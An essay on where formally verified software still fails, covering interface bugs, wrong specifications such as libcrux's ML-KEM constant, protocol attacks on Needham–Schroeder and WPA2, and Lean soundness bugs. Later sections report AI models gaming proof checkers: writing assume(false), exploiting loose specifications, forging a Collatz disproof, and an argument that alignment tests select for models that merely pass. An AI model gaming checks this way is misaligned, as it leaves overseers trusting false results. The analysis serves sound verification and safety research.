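The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network, but the interface code sent messages by UDP, a simple internet protocol that may lose, duplicate or reorder them. Lost messages caused a second bug, because the server never resent them and could then refuse later updates that depended on them. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties their model states, but the bug arose because UDP does not guarantee those properties.

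Most of the other interface bugs came from similar misunderstandings about the network, the disk or a library. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters inside a client's data, so a client could insert extra commands and cause later requests to return the wrong values. When Verdi saved a snapshot of its state, it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, and a crash at that moment lost the data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar were meant to show only that the servers never give a wrong answer, and a server that has stopped does not violate that property.

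One of the 11 bugs is hard to classify as an interface-code bug. Verdi's leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. It crashed in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the environment the code runs in, since the proof doesn't cover memory. For an operator, this could be the worst of the 11, because the recovering server could crash one leader after another until the whole service stopped.

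#### A missing requirement and a silent prover

A client that receives no answer will send its request again, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification had a bug and did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off duplicate detection, the server still passed verification, so verification would not have caught a programmer breaking that feature by accident. To confirm the gap, the researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of its sample application, a counter, and proved in Dafny that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter in any state.

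IronFleet's developers knew that the specification did not require the servers to handle each request exactly once. They had set out to prove linearizability, roughly that the group of servers behaves like one server handling requests one at a time, and they did not take that to include exactly-once handling. They did not regard the omission as a bug, but they added a comment to the code to make it clear. The researchers counted it anyway, because applications commonly expect the guarantee and would return wrong results without it.

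In Chapar, the faulty specification was a check in a sample photo-sharing program. It was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo, but it tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

The most alarming of the tool bugs was in NuBuild, the program that ran the verifier on each of IronFleet's files. NuBuild read the verifier's output to decide whether a file had passed, but it stopped at the summary line, which gives the number of errors found, and so missed any later message that the prover had died. A prover that has died finds no errors, so NuBuild reported success and built the program. The prover supplied with IronFleet could not start, because it combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. As a result, NuBuild accepted every program, including one that asserted that false is true. The researchers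 noticed only because they ran into both faults together. Even with the right libraries, a shortage of memory on one machine in a cluster could have had the same effect on a single file.

They repaired NuBuild by changing the order in which it looked for the two messages. Another tool bug made the verifier report that the files had passed when a user interrupted it from the keyboard. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

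#### The comparison with unverified systems

To see what kinds of bug occur without verification, the researchers sampled confirmed bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. After they discarded minor bugs, 555 were left. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one protocol bug.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the 16 bugs directly with the 555. The unverified systems have many more features and enormous numbers of users to report faults, while the verified ones were research prototypes that the researchers searched closely by hand. The comparison of 12 protocol bugs with none also needs care, because eight of the 12 were in Cassandra, by far the largest of the four unverified systems. LogCabin, which implements the same protocol as Verdi, had only one that year. At that rate, finding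 none in Verdi would not be very surprising even if the proof had prevented none. Finding none across three verified systems, after a search aimed at protocol errors, is more impressive, but the numbers are still small.

Few of the sampled bugs in ordinary systems were in the parts these proofs covered. Protocol errors made up about 2% of the 555 bugs. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, and the verified prototypes lacked most of that functionality.

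The researchers duplicated packets and cut off disk writes on purpose, so they could find the 16 bugs without real users or a real outage. That matters for the dispute about trials before and after release. They later built a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16, mainly by testing the interface between verified and unverified code. One part of the toolkit removes or alters random pieces of a program and checks whether the proof still passes. When run on three functions in IronFleet, it rediscovered the missing requirement about duplicates after an average of 18 attempts in the easiest case and about 8,000 in the hardest. The toolkit misses three of the bugs, including Verdi's stack overflow.

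### A library that AI agents wrote and another AI attacked

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing it and then decompressing the result gives back the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, so much depends on the library's other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format itself.

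In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), Gopinathan described using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack the library over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, together with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib, the standard compression library.

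They found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine n can be as large as 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the sum then wraps round to 23. The runtime allocates only 23 bytes, then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. It is the same kind of overflow as in the binary-search programs, and it was present in every version of Lean up to that time.

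The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A ZIP file's header records the size of its contents. lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's actual size, a check that the usual `unzip` program makes. A tiny file whose header recorded several exabytes of contents therefore made lean-zip run out of memory and stop.

The hundred million runs are weak evidence for the proofs, because the tools Claude used detect crashes and memory errors. They would not have caught a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong bytes, which is the error the theorem rules out. Lean also largely protects code against memory errors, whether or not there is a theorem about what the code computes, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system for the clean result. The test is better evidence about the software around the verified code, since it took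 one weekend to find a serious flaw in a component that every Lean program depends on.

### When one mistake is enough

Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for the absence of protocol bugs. In ordinary software, a single mistake can cause a failure. Verified code can violate a proved property only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or the checker that hides it. IronFleet's missing requirement, for example, would hide a bug that makes a server repeat requests, but not one that makes two machines disagree about the order of requests. Interface code lacks this protection, so a single mistake there can cause a failure.

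How much protection this gives depends on whether the two mistakes are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the code contains a certain error, and a 1 in 20 chance that the specification has a gap that would hide it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 400. Now suppose that half of the time the code error comes from misunderstanding what users need, and that the specification's author shares the misunderstanding. The chance of both is then at least 1 in 40. The proof still helps, but the error is at least ten times as likely to go undetected as it would be if the mistakes were independent.

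Bentley's binary search and its proof both relied on the assumption that integers have no upper limit, so the proof did not reveal the error that this assumption caused in the program.

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson on N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently in the hope that they will not all make the same errors. Knight and Leveson found a substantial number of correlated errors. When Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, however, no two unrelated compilers ever produced the same wrong result for a test program. They suggest that this is because most compiler bugs arise in internal stages that are designed differently in each compiler. A specification and the code that implements it are usually less independent than that, because the same small team often writes both from the same understanding of the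 problem. Knight and Leveson's result therefore seems the better guide to whether a specification and its code will share errors.

The derived version of CompCert came close to such a failure. It targets a processor that can read from an invalid address without stopping the program, and the developers specified that such a read returns 0, as they understood from the manual. But the manual was describing addresses that the processor's memory hardware treats as invalid. CompCert's model also treats an address just past the end of a variable as invalid, and the hardware will often read that address and return whatever is there. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a compiler optimisation could have relied on getting 0 from such an address and been wrong despite a complete proof. Whoever wrote it would have been relying on the same misreading as the specification. The developers corrected the specification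 to allow any result.

The specification can also lose its independence from the code during the proof. When a proof attempt fails, the engineer has to decide whether the code or the specification is at fault. Changing the specification is often right, as it was many times in the seL4 project. But an engineer who changes it only to match the code copies the code's error into the specification that was meant to catch it.

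Something similar happens when whoever writes the code is searching for anything that will pass. The language model that returned an empty list and proved it correct did so because its search led to the one place where the specification was loose, not because a coding error happened to coincide with that gap. Multiplying the small probabilities of a coding error and a specification gap doesn't estimate the risk in such a case, because the search is likely to find a program that fits any gap it can reach.

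The two-mistake argument covers only properties that someone has proved. Verdi's proof did not cover stack memory, so a single oversight about memory could stop the whole service. A fault in the tools also doesn't have to match a particular programming error if it is broad enough. While IronFleet's prover was failing to start, NuBuild would have hidden any error a programmer made.

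## Proofs of the wrong property

People make mistakes in specifications as they do in code, and a proof against a mistaken specification establishes the wrong property. IronFleet's specification left out a guarantee its users would expect, and the HACL* team twice had to correct a specification along with the verified code. Researchers have found similar gaps in another cryptographic library, in the analysis of two well-known network protocols, and in what the seL4 proof covers. We know of these cases because someone looked for them or devised an attack. Nobody has counted the specifications that turned out to be right, so the cases can show how wrong specifications arise and persist, but not how common they are.

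### A wrong constant in libcrux

Cryspen, the company where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, maintains libcrux, the Rust library that reuses some HACL* code. For newer algorithms, the company writes the Rust itself, translates it into F* with a tool called hax, and does the proofs there. One of these is ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standard FIPS 203 defines it.

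ML-KEM computes with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, a sender compresses each number to d bits, which leaves 2ᵈ possible values. The receiver decompresses a value x by multiplying it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round a division by adding half the divisor to the number being divided, then dropping the remainder. Half of 2ᵈ is 2ᵈ⁻¹, so the correct formula is (3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹)/2ᵈ, rounded down.

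The specification in libcrux had (3329x + 1664)/2ᵈ instead. The constant 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and it belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3,329. Whoever wrote the specification had apparently used it in both places. Kobeissi, a cryptographer, described the error in February 2026 on the blog of his consultancy, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. (The current version of the post calls Cryspen "CE Labs".)

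For d = 4 and x = 1, the correct formula gives (3329 + 8)/16 = 208.56, which rounds down to 208. The specification gives (3329 + 1664)/16 = 312.06, which rounds down to 312. Compression turns every number from 105 to 312 into 1. ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors to its numbers, which may push 312 out of that range but not 208, which is in the middle. The secret message uses d = 1, for which the specification turns a 0 bit into 832. Compression turns 833 into 1, so the smallest upward error would flip the bit. A program written to this specification would almost always have decrypted messages wrongly.

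Symbolic Software's post slightly overstates the problem by reporting that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d it lists. The claim holds for four of the values, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

The Rust code in libcrux used the correct formula, so nobody's messages were affected, but the code disagreed with its specification and nobody noticed for 18 months. F* never checked a proof that the code met the specification, because the project's build files put the relevant module on a list of modules that F* accepts without checking. The proof was therefore "admitted" rather than verified, yet a status table in the project's documentation had "yes" in all three columns for that module, including the one for correctness.

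The code returns 208 where the specification requires 312, so any attempt to prove that they match would have failed, and an engineer would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software therefore can't be right that finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The case is stronger evidence against leaving proofs unfinished than against using proofs.

A second error, in another file of the specification, survived in the same way. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM first converts them using the number-theoretic transform (NTT), then multiplies them entry by entry. It must convert the product back before adding it to a polynomial in ordinary form. Encryption does this twice, but the specification left out the conversion back the second time. The Rust code and the English comment above it were right both times, but the code's formal postcondition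 repeated the specification's mistake.

The third error was in a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one. The lemma stated that every 12-bit number read by a certain function fits in a single bit. F* would have rejected this, but the build files skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that turned on the full check. A developer had added the lemma in a change whose description included the words "remove admit", replacing a step openly marked as unproved with a false statement that looked proved.

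### The wider audit and Cryspen's position

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the audit that describes these errors, lists thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, that escaped verification in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in specifications or proofs, the three in ML-KEM and one in ML-DSA, an algorithm for digital signatures. Cryspen's fast version of ML-DSA uses special instructions on Intel-type processors. F* cannot analyze those instructions, so the developers described them with axioms, which are statements that F* accepts without proof. According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, an outside summary of the paper by Red Sky Alliance, the axiom for multiplication multiplied a number by itself instead of by the second number, so 3 times 5 would be 9. A proof that used this axiom could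 pass every check in F* and still reach a false conclusion.

Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types:

- A processor-specific operation behaves differently from its model. libcrux's substitute for one such operation passed the wrong arguments, so the same starting value produced different keys on two kinds of Arm computer.
- Code that calls verified routines omits a check or mishandles an error. The standard that hpke-rs implements requires programs to stop if a shared secret consists entirely of zeros, which an attacker can force, but hpke-rs did not check.
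- A specification is consistent but lacks a rule that some users need. Certain signatures have two valid forms, and Bitcoin's rules allow only one of them so that nobody can alter a transaction's identifier. libcrux accepted both.
- Code that joins verified parts puts them together wrongly. One wrapper fixed five bits of a secret value before hashing it instead of afterwards, which cut the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹.
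- The specification or the proof is itself wrong, as with the decompression formula.

The errors that harmed users, or could have, were in unverified code. One, a mix-up over byte order between versions of the code for different processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs's message counter. Many encryption methods combine each message with a stream of bits computed from the key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. hpke-rs derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter. Its overflow check used a limit that no 32-bit number can reach, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces began to repeat. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Rust software, rates this flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

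Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but he judges that Amazon manages them better. Amazon states that it has verified only parts of the library, runs the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and records what it has proved for which processors. The proofs still have substantial limits. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody*, a paper on proofs of this kind, explains that they cover only inputs of certain fixed sizes, chosen to exercise every branch and boundary condition in the code. Readers can therefore tell that the theorems are weaker than ones about messages of every length.

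Cryspen replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published his first findings. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far, and that he would be especially interested in any that verification should have caught. He described the library as young and still in pre-release. He said that each part's verification status was documented and that Cryspen had begun making its documentation more exact. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors in response.

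Whether they refute Bhargavan depends on how one reads "verified code". In ML-KEM the executable code was right, and the errors were in a specification and a lemma, which nobody runs. But the status table listed those modules as proved correct, and F* had not checked the proofs. His statement that any change must "reverify all the code before being merged" is harder to defend, because the build files that Symbolic Software quotes skip the slow modules unless someone sets an option. Cryspen later acknowledged some of the findings in unverified code. An advisory for hpke-rs in the GCVE vulnerability database, last modified in late March 2026, credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter overflow and the missing check for zeros.

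Both sides have something to gain. Cryspen sells high-assurance software, and Bhargavan wrote the two specification files that contained the first two errors. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and has released a rival to hpke-rs, which it advertises as faster. The firm also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and later adopting them under another name. Claims about motives are hard for outsiders to judge, but anyone can check the claims about formulas, for example by computing 4,993/16.

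Kobeissi's later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), concerns a less visible gap, between the Rust code and the F* version that hax produces from it. It presents five examples of insecure cryptographic code that compile, pass their tests and go through the translation without a warning. In some of them the F* version behaves differently from the Rust, so a proof about the F* version need not hold for the Rust. Kobeissi wrote these examples to show that the gap exists, and did not find them in a released library.

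### Needham–Schroeder and WPA2

Anyone who compares libcrux's specification with FIPS 203 can see the error in the specification. An error is harder to notice when every line of a specification is right but it covers too few situations. *Pre-QED* (2026) illustrates this with a small library for reading data. Its developers test it with a short program that opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. An automated pipeline proves that this program cannot crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If the data is 100 bytes long and a program reads 64 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 64 and runs 28 bytes past the end. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover this case because the test program reads only once.

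The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, had a gap of this kind for 17 years. It lets two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over a network. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only its owner can read. *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* sets out the steps: Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted for Bob; Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice; and Alice sends his number back, encrypted for Bob. According to *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, the protocol is supposed to guarantee that the last message came from Alice and that only she and Bob know his number.

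In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, one of the protocol's inventors, analysed it using a logic for reasoning about what each party is entitled to believe. They raised a concern about how the parties obtain each other's keys, but the result was otherwise favourable, since each party could conclude that it shared secret numbers with the other. The logic allowed for hostile outsiders but did not try to deal with a dishonest participant.

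*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how a dishonest participant could impersonate another. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, who has a legitimate key. She sends him her number and her name. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and passes them on. Bob believes that Alice is contacting him and replies with her number and his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, so he forwards it to her. Alice recognises her number, assumes that the reply is from Mallory, and sends Bob's number back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory now knows Bob's number and can complete the exchange with Bob in Alice's name. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can give orders about Alice's account.

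No one broke any encryption, and Alice and Bob followed the rules exactly. The repair is to put Bob's name into his reply. Alice expects Mallory's name there, so she stops. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) describes finding the attack with a model checker called FDR. Lowe used the same tool to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system, then proved that this implies security in a system of any size. Formal analysis found the flaw and supported the repair once the model included a dishonest participant, without a real theft to prompt it.

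WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks for many years. Under WPA2, a phone and an access point exchange four messages to set up a session key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. Their analysis had a gap concerning what happens after the two sides agree on the key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a key reinstallation attack, called KRACK, that violates neither of the proven properties.

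The phone installs the session key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Many phones and computers responded to the repeated message by installing the same key again, which also reset the packet number used as the nonce. They then encrypted new data with a key and nonce they had already used.

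The effect is the same as with the counter in hpke-rs. If the key and nonce produce a stream of bits S, the device encrypts a first message m₁ as m₁ ⊕ S and a second message m₂ as m₂ ⊕ S, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker who applies ⊕ to the two encrypted messages gets m₁ ⊕ m₂, because the two copies of S cancel. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can then recover m₂ without learning the key.

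The 2005 proof did not model key installation, so it could not rule out installing the same key twice. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with a small, backward-compatible change that stops a device from reinstalling a key it is already using. Repeated messages were part of the WPA2 standard, and engineers already knew that nonces must not repeat, so specification writers could have combined the two facts in 2005. They would have had to ask what the encryption required from the handshake, as well as what the handshake was supposed to achieve.

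### Time in seL4

The seL4 specification defines what each system call does, but not how long it may take. A kernel that took a second to react to an urgent signal would still satisfy the correctness theorem. Klein and colleagues point out that medical implants and aircraft systems need timing guarantees as well. To keep the proof manageable, the team had the kernel run with interrupts mostly switched off, so a signal that arrives during a long operation has to wait. To find the longest possible delay, researchers needed a separate analysis of the kernel's binary code, done outside Isabelle with its own detailed model of the hardware.

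The proof that seL4 can keep one program's information from another is also limited because none of the kernel's formal models include time. A program may be able to send a secret by making an operation run slower or faster while another program measures the difference. The theorem gives very little assurance about such channels, and Klein and colleagues say some are known to exist in seL4. The models also leave out most of the processor's internal state, such as its caches, and a program might be able to leave a trace there that the next one could find.

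The theorem also has practical conditions. It applies only if every interrupt except the timer's is switched off, because seL4 does not fully separate one program's interrupts from another's. Device drivers then have to keep checking their hardware for events. Klein and colleagues list these conditions and suggest that security reviewers use them to look for the attacks that remain possible. The weakness they describe is the same sort of omission as in WPA2, but they reported it themselves.

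### How to test a specification

No verifier can determine whether a specification expresses what people need, so people have to test the specification by other means. One way, which Fonseca and colleagues used on IronFleet, is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. This can also reveal a proof that nobody is checking. If someone had put a wrong constant into libcrux's Rust code for decompression, the admitted proof would still have succeeded, which would have been a clear warning. The method works only for the kinds of fault that a person or tool introduces.

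Another way is to prove things about the specification itself, by writing down simple facts that any correct version must satisfy. For decompression, one such fact is that 0 should decompress to 0. The faulty formula fails this check, giving 104 when d = 4. But the choice of fact matters a great deal. A more impressive-looking theorem is that decompressing a value and then compressing the result returns the original value, and the faulty formula satisfies this for every x and every d that ML-KEM uses. When d = 4, it decompresses 1 to 312 instead of 208, but 312 is still just inside the range that compresses to 1. A limit on rounding error would have caught the fault. With d = 4, compressing a number and then decompressing it with the correct formula never moves it by more than 104, while the faulty formula can move it by 208.

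For whole systems, security proofs like those for the seL4 kernel help check that the specification describes what people want. A reader can't easily tell from thousands of lines describing system calls whether one program could overwrite another's memory. A theorem that the specification forbids this settles the question. Klein and colleagues value these proofs partly because they state what people want from a kernel more plainly than the specification does.

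Some specifications can also be run like programs. Cryspen automatically tests its Rust code against published examples with known answers. Running the same examples through the ML-KEM specification would probably have exposed both of its errors at once. Comparing independent programs helps less, because it tests only the code. The blog post *Cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports about 10 million runs that compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other libraries and found no disagreement, which is good evidence that the code was right. The next post, *Cross checking post quantum kem part 3*, adds that if every library contains the same misreading of a clause in the standard, they will all agree and the test will pass.

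Independent readers can catch errors that all of these methods miss, provided they start from what users need or from the published standard. Someone outside the company found the errors in libcrux by reading the files. *Verification Theatre* sets out a procedure for this that, according to Red Sky Alliance, needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The reader finds out which modules the build files exclude from checking, compares constants, steps and bounds in the specification with the standard, confirms that the proofs reach the solver, and then checks the public documentation against the build files. This would not have helped much with Needham–Schroeder, because the protocol had no standard that mentioned dishonest participants, so a reader would have needed to ask who else might take part.

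The amount of specification that people have to read is growing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's software down to the machine code. Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of processor instructions that people have to trust. That is about three times as long as the C code of the original seL4 kernel, and a single wrong constant in it could matter.

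Even a well-tested specification can get worse later if engineers relax it to make a failed proof succeed. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) warns that a team with a release date will be tempted to do this. He argues that it is harder to spot than a decision to ship with a known bug, because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. Someone has to agree to leave a known bug open in the tracker, whereas a weakened specification leaves a finished proof and no open entry. Sistany doesn't count how often this happens, but the incentive is easy to see, and unjustified changes are harder to recognise because some changes to a specification are legitimate.

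He recommends that teams treat every specification change as relevant to security and review it as carefully as a code change. He says they should adopt this rule before the first deadline, because when the deadline comes, the people deciding whether to relax the specification will also be the ones who want to ship.

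## Errors in the tools that check proofs

A good specification doesn't help if the proof assistant accepts an invalid proof. Proof assistants are large programs with many search procedures and simplifiers that their developers keep changing, and they have bugs like any other software. Their designers try to ensure that most of these bugs can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

Edinburgh LCF, a system from the late 1970s, set the pattern for one kind of proof assistant. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, a theorem in such a system is a value of a special type, and other code can create one only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. A faulty search procedure may therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot create a theorem without one. In Lean and Rocq, search procedures instead write out a complete proof, which the proof checker, usually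 called the kernel, then checks. The soundness of both designs depends on the small trusted part being correct, according to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a page of teaching material from Peano Lab.

A soundness bug is an error that makes the checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug makes every result doubtful, because if the checker accepts both P and not-P, any statement Q can be proved. P implies "P or Q", and not-P rules out P, so Q must be true. Q could be "this program never leaks a key". People usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a short proof of False, a statement that is false by definition.

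### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the summer of 2026, the conjecture was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no admitted steps, and Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had attacked lean-zip that spring, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers say they published a fix an hour after the report, in an account excerpted in skybrian's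 discussion-site post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking switched on.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that it has the right type. If Lean can mistake a value of one type for a value of another, it can accept a value as a proof of a statement that the value does not prove.

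The checker mishandled certain data types that refer to themselves. A tree, for example, can consist of a number and a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the checker generates a helper type, here for lists of trees. Some container types take an argument that none of their data uses, known as a phantom parameter. The helper type omitted that argument, so the checker never examined it and could miss an expression of the wrong type there. Lean does check these arguments earlier, when it reads the user's code, so ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug. A metaprogram, a program that builds definitions and proofs, can trigger it by sending the definition straight to the checker.

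nanoda did examine the argument, but a version from the week before had an unrelated bug. An expression that extracts a field from a record names the type of record it expects, and the old nanoda did not compare that name with the record's actual type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof contained, in the one place where Lean did not look, an expression that the old nanoda would let through.

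Two unrelated bugs in programs by different people would rarely affect the same proof by chance, but this proof had been constructed to exploit both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug.

### Other faults in Lean and Rocq

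Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The checker had failed to reject one kind of definition when it contained a free variable, a placeholder for something nobody has supplied. The developers play this bug down in Lean's release notes (2026), with some reason. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the checker could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. For proofs that may be dishonest, the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which rechecks an exported copy of the proof. This bug did not affect comparator, although the Collatz bug did, as the developers acknowledge in their notice of that bug.

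De Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could let a false proof pass comparator. A researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven faults in Rocq.

On 21 August, Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 described several more errors, including some that OpenAI's internal models had exploited. One involved how the checker decides whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts a false equality but sometimes misses a true one. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To avoid repeating work, the checker grouped expressions it had found equal, so once it had compared A with B and B with C, it would also report that A equals C. That conclusion is true, but the checker's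 answer now depended on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent used this to make the checker generate a rule whose stated type didn't match what the rule computed, and then derived False from it. The repaired checker stores the result for each pair separately.

The checker also relies on the software underneath it. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when its count falls to zero. The count was a 32-bit number, so it could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and Lean would then free memory it was still using. An attacker could have used this to prove False. Official Linux builds also included an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, whose bugs could make Lean accept wrong results.

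A sound checker may not be enough if the software around it misleads the user, as IronFleet's build tool did when its prover had stopped unexpectedly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was outside the checker, in a function that extracts parts of text.

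### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith. An honest mistake usually leaves a gap in the argument, which the checker catches. To trigger the Collatz bug, someone has to bypass Lean's normal input, pick a type with a phantom parameter and put an ill-typed expression in it. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a vulnerability guide, the published demonstration also pads two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) collide, which defeats the checker's cache. Someone verifying an operating system would not do all this by accident. Donaldson, whose job is finding bugs in verification tools, writes that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous those bugs are.

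Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's forum in December that an AI might exploit a soundness bug to make a bad proof look believable, but thought that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare so far. Lean's release notes included a case of such exploitation seven months later.

Searching for a proof over many attempts changes the odds that an accepted proof is real, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand gives a real proof of some theorem and one in a million gives a fake that the checker accepts. About one accepted proof in a thousand is then fake. If only one attempt in a hundred million gives a real proof of a much harder theorem, and fakes are as easy to find as before, 99% of the accepted proofs will be fake. If the statement is false, all of them will be. A system that learns from its successes makes the problem worse, because once it has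 found a fake that the checker accepts, it can use the same trick again.

Kumar's proof lasted three days, partly because a refutation of the Collatz conjecture was bound to make experts suspicious. A forged proof that an obscure program is secure might have lasted much longer because it would have attracted less attention.

### Tests that select AI models

Developers of AI models also run searches of this kind. Training pushes a model towards answers that score well, and developers then choose among versions partly by their test results. When the score comes from a proof tool, this process has already exposed weak spots. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a system called AlphaVerus, whose model learned to satisfy the verifier by writing `assume(false)`, which tells it to accept a contradiction as true. The filters of another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate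 proofs as unsafe. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) argues that the published pass rates of AI provers mix real successes with unfaithful proofs, mistranslated statements and vacuous problems.

The same arithmetic applies to a test of alignment. If well-behaved models are rare among the candidates, and models that merely do well on the test are more common, most of the models that pass will not be well-behaved. This matters less if developers run the test once, on a finished model, because that involves very little selection. It matters more if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, because they are then searching for any model that can pass, whether or not it is well-behaved.

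The analogy is weaker for discovering and repairing failures. A proof of False is indisputable evidence of a fault, whereas people can argue at length about whether a model's behaviour shows that a test was faulty. After a repair, anyone can run old proofs through the checker again to see which ones fail, and this takes little computing time. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, the official checker takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest takes about one minute. Repairing an alignment test may reveal that a model is bad, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

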